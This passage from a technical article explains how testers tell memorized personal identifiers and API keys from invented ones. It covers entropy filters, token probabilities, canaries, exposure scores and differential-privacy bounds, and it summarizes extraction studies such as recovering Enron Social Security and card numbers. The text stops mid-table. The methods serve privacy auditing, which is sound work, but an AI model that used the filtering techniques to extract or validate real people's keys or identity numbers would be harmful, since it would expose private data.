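An average over 50,000 web contacts is also a poor guide to numbers that appear on many pages. In Huang and colleagues' study, the addresses that the largest model completed correctly had occurred a median of about 30 times in the Enron emails, compared with six for all the addresses tested. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled repetition by planting biographies of fictional people, which included randomly generated email addresses and UUIDs, in the training data. After training on 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion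 parameters got nearly 100 percent of the missing details right when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. That figure includes details a model could infer, such as nationality from birthplace, and accuracy varied by type of detail, so it may not apply to UUIDs alone.

When the prompt contained only the name, accuracy was much lower. The surrounding text evidently helps a model recall a detail even when the model cannot infer the detail from that text. Testers who remove the whole context to get rid of clues may therefore also remove what the model needs for recall. Editing only the clue, as in the fax example, is better.

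Other studies of English-language models have found higher rates. Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia 6.9B up to 80 tokens of the original text and found that it completed 13.6 percent of 483 real items, including about 20 percent of the email addresses. The rate for phone numbers was 3 to 5 percent, or only six of 142. The main results do not control for clues in the prompt. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that 5,000 prompts with a blank email header led GPT-J-6B to print an average of 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails. This result is harder to attribute to clues because the prompts named nobody, but a model that had learned Enron's address pattern could get some addresses right by filling it in with common names.

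*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses a different control. It compares a string's probability after its own prompt with its average probability after thousands of random prompts from the training data. A string that is also likely after the random prompts does not count as memorized. In the largest models studied, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would call memorized fail this test. The test should rule out placeholders and habitual numbers, but it would not rule out the fax number, because a number ending in 0143 is likely after the office's telephone number and very unlikely after a random prompt. It would pass as memorized even if the model had just added one to the telephone number.

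### Why ChatGPT's figure was so much higher

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that 16.9 percent of ChatGPT's outputs contained personal information that matched public web text. That is about 60 times the 0.28 percent figure for phone numbers from mGPT, but both figures can be right because they measure different things.

Researchers got ChatGPT to recite web text by asking it to repeat a single word forever. A phone number in a recited page is usually real. Luo and colleagues instead asked mGPT to list phone numbers, so the model had to print numbers whether or not it had memorized any. Most of the numbers it printed would be invented even if it had memorized thousands of real ones.

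The denominators differ too, because the ChatGPT figure is a share of whole outputs and covers names and web addresses as well as phone numbers. If each output contained ten details and each detail had a 2 percent chance of being real, about 18 percent of outputs would contain at least one real detail. The models also differ, and mGPT had to divide its capacity among dozens of languages.

Neither figure is strong evidence about current systems. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use specialized extraction attacks, and that training after the initial stage can introduce new personal data. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions, but that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger training set. Today's models are larger and train on far more text, so the net effect isn't obvious. Today's models are also better at using clues,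 so controlling for clues is more important.

### A Chinese identity number with the birth date in the prompt

None of these studies tested identity numbers, and *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) warns against applying its leakage rates for email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles to government identifiers. But the format of identity numbers shows what a test would need to control for.

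Suppose a prompt says that a woman was born on December 31, 1949, and registered in Beijing's Chaoyang district, as in the Chinese standard's example, and asks for her identity number. Only the three-digit sequence code and the check character are unknown, which leaves 500 possible numbers for a woman.

The clue score would miss nearly all of this. The prompt gives the district in words and the date in a different order, so the longest string it shares with the number is "1949". Those four of eighteen characters give a score of 0.22, well below the 0.5 threshold, even though the prompt determines fourteen of them. For structured identifiers, testers should count how many identifiers are still possible given the prompt, instead of how many characters overlap.

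A correct answer is stronger evidence of recall when the sequence code is harder for the model to guess. The table is for a tester who, before the test, puts the probability of recall at one in 1,000.

| How a model without memory might guess | Chance of a correct number | Probability of recall after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 500 codes, with a random check character | 1 in 5,500 | 85 percent |
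| Any of 500 codes, with the right check character | 1 in 500 | 33 percent |
| One of the 17 lowest codes for women, with the right check character | 1 in 17 | 1.7 percent |

The last row covers the earlier example of a district where 34 people share a birth date, assuming that half of them are women with the lowest available codes. A model that has learned to guess low codes would get about 59 of 1,000 such women's numbers right without having memorized any, so one correct number would be almost worthless as evidence of memorization.

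Testers usually won't know how registrars assigned the codes, but they don't need to if they ask about pairs of women with the same district and birth date. The name is then the only clue that differs. A model that is only guessing should give the first woman's number about equally often for either name. If it consistently matches the right number to the right name, it has almost certainly memorized the numbers.

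## Separating real keys from invented ones by their characters and probabilities

A model has much less to infer an access key from than an identity number, because services generate most keys at random and a person's name or birth date doesn't help. A Google API key, which lets a program use services such as Google Maps, consists of the prefix "AIzaSy" and 33 more characters. If these are random letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, each adds 6 bits of randomness, for a total of 198. A model that invents a key has to make up all 33 characters and often falls into a pattern, so keys are the easiest identifiers to sort into real and invented by appearance.

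### Measuring repetition

Shannon entropy measures how varied a set of characters is. For a stretch of text in which each character *c* makes up a share *p(c)* of the total, it is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Eight different characters have an entropy of 3 bits, and eight identical ones have zero. A long key can contain a short repetitive stretch and still have fairly high entropy overall, so testers slide a window along the key one character at a time and record the lowest entropy they find. They also measure how often the most common group of four consecutive characters occurs in the key.

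Here are both measures for two made-up strings of 16 characters.

| | k7Rz2mkb9LtRe4Wd | k7Rz2x2x2x2x2xWd |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the whole string | 3.75 bits | 2.55 bits |
| Lowest entropy in any eight-character window | 2.75 bits, in k7Rz2mkb | 1 bit, in 2x2x2x2x |
| Most occurrences of any four-character group | 1 | 4, for 2x2x |

In the first string, the lowest window contains "k" twice and six other characters once each. The "k" contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 bits and the others contribute 6 × 1/8 × 3 = 2.25 bits, so the entropy is 2.75 bits. In the second string, the lowest window contains only two distinct characters, each making up half of it, so the entropy is 1 bit.

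The two measures detect different patterns. Every eight-character window in "a3Kqa3Kqa3Kq" has an entropy of 2 bits, which is not very low, but the group "a3Kq" occurs three times. Neither measure detects runs of consecutive characters such as "abcdefgh12345678", which gets a perfect score on both because no character repeats.

### Authentic keys compared with a model's inventions

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, counted how often each four-character group occurs within a key, using 100 authentic keys from each of five providers. No group occurred more than once in any key from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI or Stripe. In keys from OpenRouter, the highest count was two. They therefore reject a key if any group occurs more than twice.

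For entropy, they use windows of eight characters and a separate minimum for each provider: 1.2 bits for OpenRouter, 1.3 for DeepSeek, 1.4 for Stripe, 1.7 for OpenAI and 1.9 for Google. The second string in the table would fail all five. Random keys rarely fail. A window can fall below Google's minimum only if it has four or fewer different characters, which should happen in fewer than one in 700 random Google keys.

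To set these limits, they also needed examples of invented keys. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on pairs of code snippets and authentic keys, and counted any key it printed outside the authentic set as a hallucination. A key recalled with one wrong character therefore counts as invented, even though it looks as random as the original. So does any real key outside the set that Qwen had memorized before the experiment. Both errors make invented keys look more like authentic ones than they are.

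The limits may also not suit other models. A model that has just been trained on real keys is unusually well prepared to imitate them, while an ordinary chatbot may invent keys with more repetition or different patterns, such as counting sequences like 1234. Zhao and colleagues chose the limits using one group of keys and ran the final evaluation on another, which guards against tuning to particular keys but not against this difference between models.

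In their evaluation, the two filters raised the share of real keys only from 6.2 to 6.9 percent among candidates that had already passed simpler checks of length, pattern and dictionary words. The filters discarded none of the 170 real keys, so the number of candidates must have fallen from about 2,730 to 2,480, and about nine in ten of the invented keys passed. Passing the filters is therefore only slight evidence that a key is real, although a key that fails them is almost certainly not a random key.

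### Token probabilities

Character entropy measures the variety of characters within a string, not how hard the string was to predict. Claude gave Irregular the same 16-character password in 18 of 50 conversations, so the model was very likely to produce it despite its length. Someone with access to the token probabilities can directly measure how predictable a string was.

*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities of 311 real and 311 invented keys from StarCoder2-15B, an open model for writing code. Each group had 100 Google API keys, 100 Stripe test keys, 100 Tencent Cloud IDs and 11 Google client IDs. A key counted as real if the service accepted it, or if it appeared in public code on GitHub and was not a usage example.

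They found four differences:

- In real keys, the first few tokens usually had low probabilities, but the probabilities then rose quickly and stayed high. By the tenth token, those in the 100 real Google keys had probabilities above 0.9.
- Tokens in real keys had higher probabilities overall. At the same tenth step, many tokens in invented keys had probabilities scattered evenly between 0 and 0.9.
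- The chosen token had a larger lead over the runner-up in real keys.
- Some invented keys became repetitive as the model wrote them, so their character entropy fell.

The rise in the first of these makes sense for a random string. At the start, the model may have several memorized keys that fit, or none. After a few characters, only one memorized key is likely to match, and the model can assign a high probability to the rest of it. An invented key has no memorized continuation. Nie and colleagues also noticed that real keys tended to consist of tokens with several characters each, while invented ones were often generated one character at a time.

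They turned these differences into four numbers for each token: its position, the average probability so far, its lead in probability over the runner-up, and the ratio of the string's entropy after the token to its entropy before. In one of their examples, the fifth token is a "2" that repeats an earlier "2". The probabilities up to that point are 0.99, 0.18, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, for an average of 0.25. The runner-up has a probability of 0.01, for a lead of 0.02. The entropy falls from 2.32 to 2.25 bits, a ratio of 0.97. All of this suggests an invented key except the initial 0.99, and that token is presumably the "Sy" found in every Google key, which the model could predict without having memorized this one.

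Nie and colleagues used these numbers to train a simple linear scorer on StarCoder2-15B, then applied it to five models. It scores individual tokens rather than whole keys. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tokens that belonged to real keys, and recall is the share of real keys' tokens that were flagged. The last column is a rough calculation from the other three.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Approximate false positive rate |
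|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4 percent |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 7 percent |
| StableCode-3B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 8 percent |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3 percent |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 37 percent |

The scorer works best on the model it was trained on but transfers fairly well to three of the others. If one in 100 printed keys were real and the scorer did as well on whole keys as on StarCoder2's tokens, only about one in five flagged keys would be real.

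Nie and colleagues attribute the poor precision on DeepSeek-Coder to a sample Tencent ID ending in "EXAMPLE", which the model had memorized. They count the ID as fake because it is nobody's secret, so the table understates how well the scorer detects recall. To find leaked secrets, the scorer also needs a list of known placeholders.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their labels count a memorized key as fake if it has expired and disappeared from GitHub, which would also make the scorer look less precise than it is.

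More seriously, a habit can produce the same probabilities as a memory. If Claude's favorite password had 16 tokens, the geometric mean of their probabilities would have been about 0.94. A scorer that looks for high, stable probabilities with large leads would very likely classify the password as real, although it was more likely a habit. Comparing the probabilities with a reference model's could help, but only if the reference model has different habits.

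Probabilities can also reveal memories that the model doesn't print. In their experiment with planted biographies, Wei and colleagues found that a model could complete a random UUID when given the full text before it and could pick the right one from ten candidates, but couldn't produce it from the person's name alone. A tester who prompted the model with only the name would have concluded that it had not memorized the UUID. But comparing candidates this way requires the tester to already know the true string.

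### Real keys and placeholders

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations for code containing secrets. Pattern matching found 1,380 conversations with something that looked like a key, but many of the strings were placeholders that ChatGPT had inserted for the user to replace. The paper's classifier uses only a string's characters to tell real keys from these placeholders.

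To remove these, they wrote a program that generated 50,000 realistic random keys and 50,000 placeholders, such as "insert_your_key", repetitive strings and template code. They calculated 43 features for each string and trained a classifier based on decision trees. The most important features were the share of digits and the entropy. On 15,000 new strings from the same program, the classifier was right 99.71 percent of the time and mistook 18 of 7,500 placeholders for real keys.

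It did much worse on the actual conversations. The researchers checked the 209 conversations it kept and, by hand, found real secrets in only 111. If it missed few real ones, it wrongly kept 98 of about 1,270 conversations, or 7.7 percent, roughly 30 times its error rate on the synthetic placeholders. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that good results on synthetic data may not carry over.

A program made up the "real" keys in the training set, so the classifier can learn what a random key looks like, but not whether one exists. If a model invented a string with enough digits and variety, the classifier would keep it. Most of the real secrets it found were not recalled from ChatGPT's training. In 84 of the 111 conversations, the user had supplied the key, so any appearance of it in ChatGPT's answer would be a copy.

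### Signals inside the model

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Before the model answers, researchers can search its hidden states for signs that it has relevant knowledge. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognizable concepts.

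Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model knows a basketball player, film, city or song. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each subject, and labeled it known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively for one group, across all four types of subject. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

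Changing these features also changed what the model did, which is better evidence of their effect than a correlation would be. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly every question about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up facts about a nonexistent player whom it had previously declined to discuss.

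For phone numbers, however, the feature indicates something slightly different from memorization, because a model can recognize a pharmacy without having memorized its number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which recognizing a name suppresses a default tendency to decline. This can misfire when the model recognizes the name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. A question about a well-known company's fax number could go wrong in the same way.

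Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that the answer itself would be wrong. The best feature had an AUC of 0.73, meaning there was a 73% chance that it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a model's hidden states to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear detector had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies.

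Obeso and colleagues used Claude with web search to label each detail as supported or not. In a check with known errors, Claude found 80.6 percent of the errors but also flagged 15.8 percent of the correct details. They also treat a detail as hallucinated if the search doesn't find enough information, so a phone number correctly recalled from a deleted page would be labeled as invented.

According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. This is a drawback for fact-checking but helps in identifying memorized numbers, which may be out of date. However, some false answers also draw on stored associations, and detectors struggle to tell these from facts. If a model knows a company's city and area code but invents the last seven digits of its phone number, much of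 the model's internal activity still reflects real recall.

Training can also make invented identifiers harder to tell from memorized ones. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorize false statements from their own reasoning in the later stages of training, strongly enough to choose them over declining to answer. If one of those statements contained an invented phone number, the model would later recall a number that never came from any record.

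It is also unclear how much hidden states add to token probabilities. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that results from hidden states need to be compared with a baseline that combines several kinds of information from the output, because good results from hidden states alone don't show how much they add. For keys, such a baseline would naturally include Nie and colleagues' scorer.

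The closest test of internal features on numbers tried to suppress memorized details rather than detect them. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on artificial clinical notes that ended with a name, patient ID, phone number and email address. For each type of detail, they looked at three depths in each model for a feature whose suppression made the correct string less likely, which gave 36 cases. They compared each result with the effect of a change of the same size in a random direction.

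Seventeen of the 36 cases looked successful when judged only by the fall in log-probability. Only one, for names in a Llama model, also had a clearly larger effect than the random change and moved the correct tokens down the model's ranking. No feature for phone numbers or patient IDs passed all three tests. In one layer of Gemma, the random change affected phone numbers about four times as much as the chosen feature did. Without the random comparison, a researcher might have mistaken that feature's effect for evidence of a specific memory for phone numbers.

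Such features may still exist. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues found that the models had clearly memorized email addresses but largely failed to memorize phone numbers and patient IDs, so there was little recall to detect. A better test would train a model until it could reliably recall random numbers assigned to some people, then check whether a detector separates these from the numbers the model invents for other people.

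### Why identity numbers are harder

Identity numbers lack most of the features that make keys easy to sort. Random numbers often repeat digits because there are only ten to choose from. A random eight-digit string falls below the 1.9-bit limit for Google keys about 4.5 percent of the time, roughly a thousand times as often as eight random characters from a Google key. The limit on repeated groups, by contrast, lets nearly every invented number through, because a nine-digit number can break it only with at least six identical digits in a row or eight that alternate between two values.

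Entropy can even rank an invented number above a real one. The Social Security number 078-05-1120, which belonged to Hilda Schrader Whitcher, has a lowest window entropy of 2.5 bits, while the obviously invented 123-45-6789 has 3 bits, the maximum. The share of digits, one of the two best features in *WildCode Revisited*, is useless when every character is a digit.

Token probabilities should transfer better to Social Security numbers, but these numbers contain fewer tokens than keys do. In Nie and colleagues' real keys, the probabilities typically took about five tokens to rise. If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a nine-digit Social Security number has only four tokens left after that. If it groups digits in threes, the whole number may be three tokens long. The finding that real keys contain longer tokens doesn't help either, because the tokenizer splits real and invented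 numbers the same way.

A model can also learn the patterns that real identity numbers follow, and then be confident without having memorized anyone's number. Suppose a prompt gives a woman's district and birth date, and the model works out the first fourteen digits of her Chinese identity number with a probability of 0.99 each. It guesses the three-digit sequence code with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 (the last digit is always even for women), then computes the check character with a probability of 0.99. The average over all eighteen characters is 0.85. A recalled key whose first five tokens averaged 0.2 and whose next fifteen averaged 0.95 would average only 0.76.

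A tester can avoid part of this problem by scoring only the characters that the prompt and the format leave open. In the Chinese example, these are the three digits of the sequence code. A model that guesses evenly gives the correct code a log-probability of −9 bits, while one that has memorized it should give it a log-probability close to zero. For an older Social Security number, the tester might score only the last four digits, in case the model has learned how the first five depend on the state and date.

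A model could still be highly confident in those remaining digits because of a habit or a memorized placeholder. If it has memorized the famous Social Security number 078-05-1120, its probabilities may look just like those for a number from a leaked file.

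## Canaries and exposure

When a model assigns a high probability to a number, a tester can't always tell whether the model memorized it, tends to produce numbers like it, or learned it as a well-known placeholder. A company that trains its own model can avoid this problem by adding a random string, called a *canary*, to the training data. The model can't infer the string from anything else, so if it assigns the string an unusually high probability, the planted copy is almost certainly the reason.

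### Planting a number and ranking it

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, start with a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They choose the digits at random, add the sentence to the training data one or more times, and train the model as usual. They then compute the probability of the same sentence with every possible nine-digit ending. The canary's *rank* is its position in that list, where the most likely number has rank 1. *Exposure* converts the rank into bits:

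exposure = log₂(size of the space) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion nine-digit strings, so the first term is 29.9 bits.

| Rank among a billion numbers | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 1 million | 10.0 bits |
| 500 million | 1 bit |
| 1 billion | 0 bits |

Someone who tries the numbers in the order the model ranks them will reach a canary with 19.9 bits of exposure on the thousandth guess. Without the model, they would need about 500 million guesses on average.

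In one experiment, the canary was 281265017. After training, it ranked first, with a log-probability of −14.6 bits. The runner-up, 281265117, differed by one digit and had a log-probability of −18.6 bits, and the next few numbers were also close variants. Even so, a user might never have seen the canary, because the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. Software that always takes the most likely next token would have gotten the first digit wrong.

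The model in this experiment was tiny by current standards, with about 600,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and five megabytes of financial news as training data. Carlini and colleagues also planted the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" in that data. Given the sentence up to "078-", the model correctly produced the remaining six digits. The planted number is Hilda Schrader Whitcher's, from the wallet card, so it would be a poor canary for a model trained on the web.

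### Estimating the rank

Scoring a billion strings is feasible for a small model, but Carlini and colleagues calculated that scoring all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit card numbers would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor. They therefore estimate the rank in one of two ways, and *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) still recommends these methods for large sets of possible strings.

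The simpler way is to score a random sample of the alternatives. If 30 of 1,000 random numbers are at least as likely as the canary, the canary is in the top 3 percent, and its exposure is −log₂(0.03), or about 5.1 bits. This works poorly for strongly memorized canaries. If none of the 1,000 numbers is as likely as the canary, the tester can conclude only that its exposure is probably above 8.4 bits, and can't distinguish an exposure of 9 bits from one of 29.

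For those cases, Carlini and colleagues fit a skew-normal distribution (a bell curve that can lean to one side) to the log-probabilities of the sampled numbers and calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the canary. In the nine-digit experiment, a goodness-of-fit test on a million numbers showed no significant difference between the curve and the data. But the test mostly checks the middle of the distribution, while the estimate depends on the extreme tail, so a difference of a bit or two between high scores is too small to rely on. The curve also extends indefinitely, so the estimate can exceed the true maximum.

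### Card and Social Security numbers in the Enron emails

In addition to planted canaries, Carlini and colleagues tested real card numbers and Social Security numbers that some Enron employees had sent by email. They trained a separate small model on each of these employees' emails and estimated the exposure of ten of the numbers.

| Type | Estimated exposure in bits | Maximum for the format |
|---|---|---|
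| Six Social Security numbers | 10, 13, 13, 16, 22, 32 | 29.9 |
| Four card numbers | 29, 36, 48, 52 | 53.2 |

The Social Security number's score of 32 bits is above the maximum because the score comes from a fitted curve. The researchers recovered that number and the card numbers with scores of 48 and 52 bits within hours, using a search that follows the most likely digits first. The search did not use the correct numbers as input, so these three recoveries are stronger evidence of memorization than the scores are.

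The others were also at risk. If the estimates are right, the Social Security number with 22 bits of exposure was among the model's 240 most likely candidates, and the card number with 36 bits was among its 146,000 or so most likely. An attacker could discard roughly nine in ten of those card numbers with the Luhn check.

The researchers trained each model on only a few megabytes of one person's email, with several passes over the data. Large models are trained on far more text, usually with fewer passes over each page. Carlini and colleagues also planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times among billions of word sequences had an exposure of only about 10 bits, and canaries that occurred very rarely showed no sign of memorization.

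### What a score means

If the model has learned nothing about a random string, the string is equally likely to have any rank. The chance of an exposure of at least *x* bits is then 2⁻ˣ, so half of such strings score 1 bit or more, a quarter score 2 or more, and about one in 1,000 scores 10 or more. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that the median exposure is 1 bit but the mean is about 1.44, because a few strings score high by chance. He recommends the median because these outliers affect it less.

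Comparing a mean exposure with the wrong chance level can make a model appear to have memorized something when it has not. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, planted 20 network addresses and computer names in security records and ranked each against 100 valid variants. They report mean exposures but compare them with a chance level of 1 bit, although the mean expected by chance for 101 candidates is 1.40 bits. With privacy protection, their Gemma and VaultGemma models had means of 1.26 to 1.54 bits, which seem slightly high compared with 1 bit but are about what chance would produce. Without protection, the four models they tested had means of 3.5 to 5.0 bits, so these had clearly memorized some of the strings.

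Exposure scores from different formats aren't directly comparable. With 101 candidates the maximum is 6.7 bits, so a string that ranks first scores lower than a nine-digit number that ranks millionth. Reports of exposure scores should include the number of candidates.

Exposure can also test claims about *differential privacy*. A training method is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the trained model can reveal very little about whether a given record was included. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each record can change the model in one training step and adding random noise.

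The mathematical guarantee is an upper limit on ε, and canaries can give a lower limit. Suppose an auditor guesses that every string scoring above the median canary was in the training data. This is right for half of the canaries. If the median exposure is E, it is wrong for a share 2⁻ᴱ of the strings that were not planted. Differential privacy does not allow the ratio of these two rates to exceed e^ε, so Jagielski obtains

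ε ≥ ln(2) × (median exposure − 1)

A median exposure of 10 bits gives ε ≥ 6.2, so a developer's promise of ε = 2 would be false, perhaps because of a programming error. But if the auditor planted each canary ten times, the lower bound for a single record falls to 0.62, because ten copies can have up to ten times the effect of one. The auditor also has to allow for sampling error. A median exposure of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, which does not prove that the model is private, since a better attack might give a higher bound.

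The lower and upper limits can be far apart. Carlini and colleagues trained a model with so little noise that its privacy guarantee, ε = 1 billion, was meaningless in practice, but the canary's exposure still fell from 31 bits to 2.8.

### Ranking a real identifier

A tester can rank a real number in the same way, by putting it into a sentence such as "Ana Ruiz's identity number is", replacing it with other valid numbers, and comparing the probabilities. This requires the model's weights, or a service that returns the probability of any submitted text. The number must not appear earlier in the text, because the model could then copy it. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on student essays containing names, phone numbers and similar details. To prevent copying, it started the context just after the last earlier mention of the same detail. It ranked each detail against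 up to 63 others of the same type, for a maximum exposure of 6 bits.

The choice of alternatives can create a high score without any memorization. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) describe this problem in *Secrets Everywhere* for models that predict people's movements. If a person's real route is ranked against random sequences of locations, the model gives the random ones low probability because nobody travels like that. Invalid or obviously wrong identity numbers have the same effect. If the tester makes the list ten times longer by adding numbers that the model finds unlikely for reasons unrelated to memorization, the true number keeps its rank and its score rises by log₂(10), or 3.3 bits.

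| Bad alternatives included in the list | Exposure a model can gain without memory |
|---|---|
| Nine-digit strings that break the format rules for Social Security numbers | 0.2 bits |
| Card numbers that fail the Luhn check | 3.3 bits |
| Social Security numbers from every area, when the model knows that the person applied in Oregon before 2011 | 7.5 bits |
| Chinese identity numbers with any birth date in an 80-year range, when the prompt gives the date | 14.8 bits |

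These are the gains if the model rejects every bad alternative. A model that can't compute the Luhn check, for instance, gains nothing from the second row. As when scoring token probabilities, the tester should vary only the parts the model can't infer. For a Chinese number with the district, birth date and sex in the prompt, that leaves 500 candidates and a maximum exposure of 9 bits.

The model can still favor some of the remaining candidates. If it tends to produce low sequence codes, a woman whose code is 002 will rank near the top whether or not her number was in the training data. Familiar numbers can also lower exposure. Kapelinski and Kreutz used both realistic addresses and ones that internet standards reserve for examples in documentation. In the unprotected version of Alibaba's Qwen3, realistic addresses and names had a mean exposure of 4.9 bits, compared with 3.9 for the documentation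 ones, and two of the other three models showed smaller differences in the same direction. They attribute this to the model having already learned the documentation addresses and giving their neighbors similar probabilities, which made the planted ones stand out less.

A reference model can correct for such preferences. The tester computes each candidate's log-probability under both models and ranks the candidates by the difference. Suppose these are the four most likely sequence codes for a woman named in the prompt.

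| Sequence code | Model under test | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | −2.0 bits | −2.0 bits | 0 |
| 004 | −3.0 bits | −3.0 bits | 0 |
| 006 | −3.5 bits | −3.5 bits | 0 |
| 248 | −5.0 bits | −11.0 bits | 6.0 bits |

If her real code is 002, it ranks first and has the maximum exposure of 9 bits, but the reference model assigns it the same probability, so there is no evidence of memorization. If her real code is 248, it ranks fourth, for an exposure of 7 bits, but the model under test assigns it 64 times the probability that the reference model does. If no other code has as large a gap, memorization is the best explanation.

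Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that the correction depends on the reference model. A general language model accounts for ordinary language but not for what the model under test learned from its task. If that model was fine-tuned (trained further) on Chinese personnel files, it may have learned that low codes are common, while the general model has not. They therefore split the training data in half at random and train a model on each half in the same way. Comparing the two models cancels out what both learned, and what remains comes from individual records. But a single pair of models gives a noisy result, and a number that occurs in both halves cancels out too. Carlini and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for secrets in training data by looking for sentences on which two such models disagreed. The method missed some secrets, and it can't reliably find one that occurs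 twice.

Outsiders can't train a version of Gemini on half its data for comparison. If a model was fine-tuned from an openly available one, the original model is a reasonable reference, with the limitation just described. Otherwise, the tester can keep the same model and change the name in the prompt, as in the earlier test with pairs of women who share a district and birth date.

### The bias from testing a number that the model printed

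This test is unreliable for a number that a chatbot has just given someone, like Fernando's. A model prints numbers to which it assigns high probability, so a printed number will usually rank high even if the model invented it.

A model that has memorized nothing can still have a favorite digit at each of nine positions. If it chooses the favorite half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine digits, half of the numbers it prints will contain at least five favorites. Any such number ranks among the top 891,000 of a billion, so its exposure is at least 10.1 bits. A number that the tester picked at random would reach that score about once in 1,100 tries. If the software always takes the most likely digit, the printed number ranks first and scores 29.9 bits, the same as a perfectly memorized canary.

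A reference model reduces this bias but does not remove it. Suppose two models have memorized no numbers, but one overuses the digit 4 and the other overuses 7. The first model's numbers will contain many 4s, so they will be more likely under that model than under the second. The average difference in log-probability over everything a model prints is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities.

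The tester can also use the earlier control with invented people here, by calculating the same score for each number the model gives for those people. If 30 percent of those numbers score as high as Fernando's, his score is no evidence of recall.

Results from Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a string's presence in the training data isn't enough to show that a model memorized it, either. They examined a public set of test passages that each occur only once in the training data, and about 40 percent were so commonplace that the model also assigned them high probability after unrelated prompts.

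It is better to choose the numbers without looking at the model's output. A volunteer can supply their own number, or the tester can take identifiers from a document that the model may have trained on. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, took strings such as cryptocurrency addresses and file hashes from such documents. Software produces these strings by a known and effectively random process, so the researchers could generate 127 new ones in the same format for each real one. If the model did not train on the document, each real string should be equally likely to have any rank among the 128.

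The test worked well for groups of strings. With 100 real identifiers from each source, it detected every set that the models had trained on and flagged none that they had not. A single string gave very weak evidence. With Pythia 12B, the AUC for distinguishing real strings from generated ones was 0.72 for GitHub and 0.50, the chance level, for the programming forum Stack Exchange. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the researchers detected no more than about 2 percent of the real GitHub strings.

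Rossi and colleagues also tried deliberately faulty alternatives, with the wrong capitalization or one character too many or too few. These produced false positives because the model could reject them on format alone. The method should therefore work much better for Aadhaar numbers, which were designed to be random, than for Social Security numbers from before 2011. To generate suitable alternatives for those, a tester would need to reproduce the order in which the agency assigned them.

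### How the training task changes the result

In October 2026, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues reported in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that the same canary can have almost any exposure, depending on how the training data present it. They fine-tuned existing models on several tasks, including one in which the model reads a bank customer's message and identifies what the customer wants. The canaries were messages with an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code, and the model had to include both in its answer. In some training runs, the message contained the code. In others, "[redacted]" replaced it, so the model could answer correctly only by remembering which code belonged to which message.

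The researchers then hid the code in every message and ranked it against all 10,000 possible codes, so the maximum exposure was 13.3 bits. They ran a similar experiment in which the model read a longer code from a screenshot. That experiment used 20,000 candidates, so the maximum was 14.3 bits.

| Model and task | Median exposure when the code was visible in training | Median exposure when it was hidden in training |
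|---|---|---|
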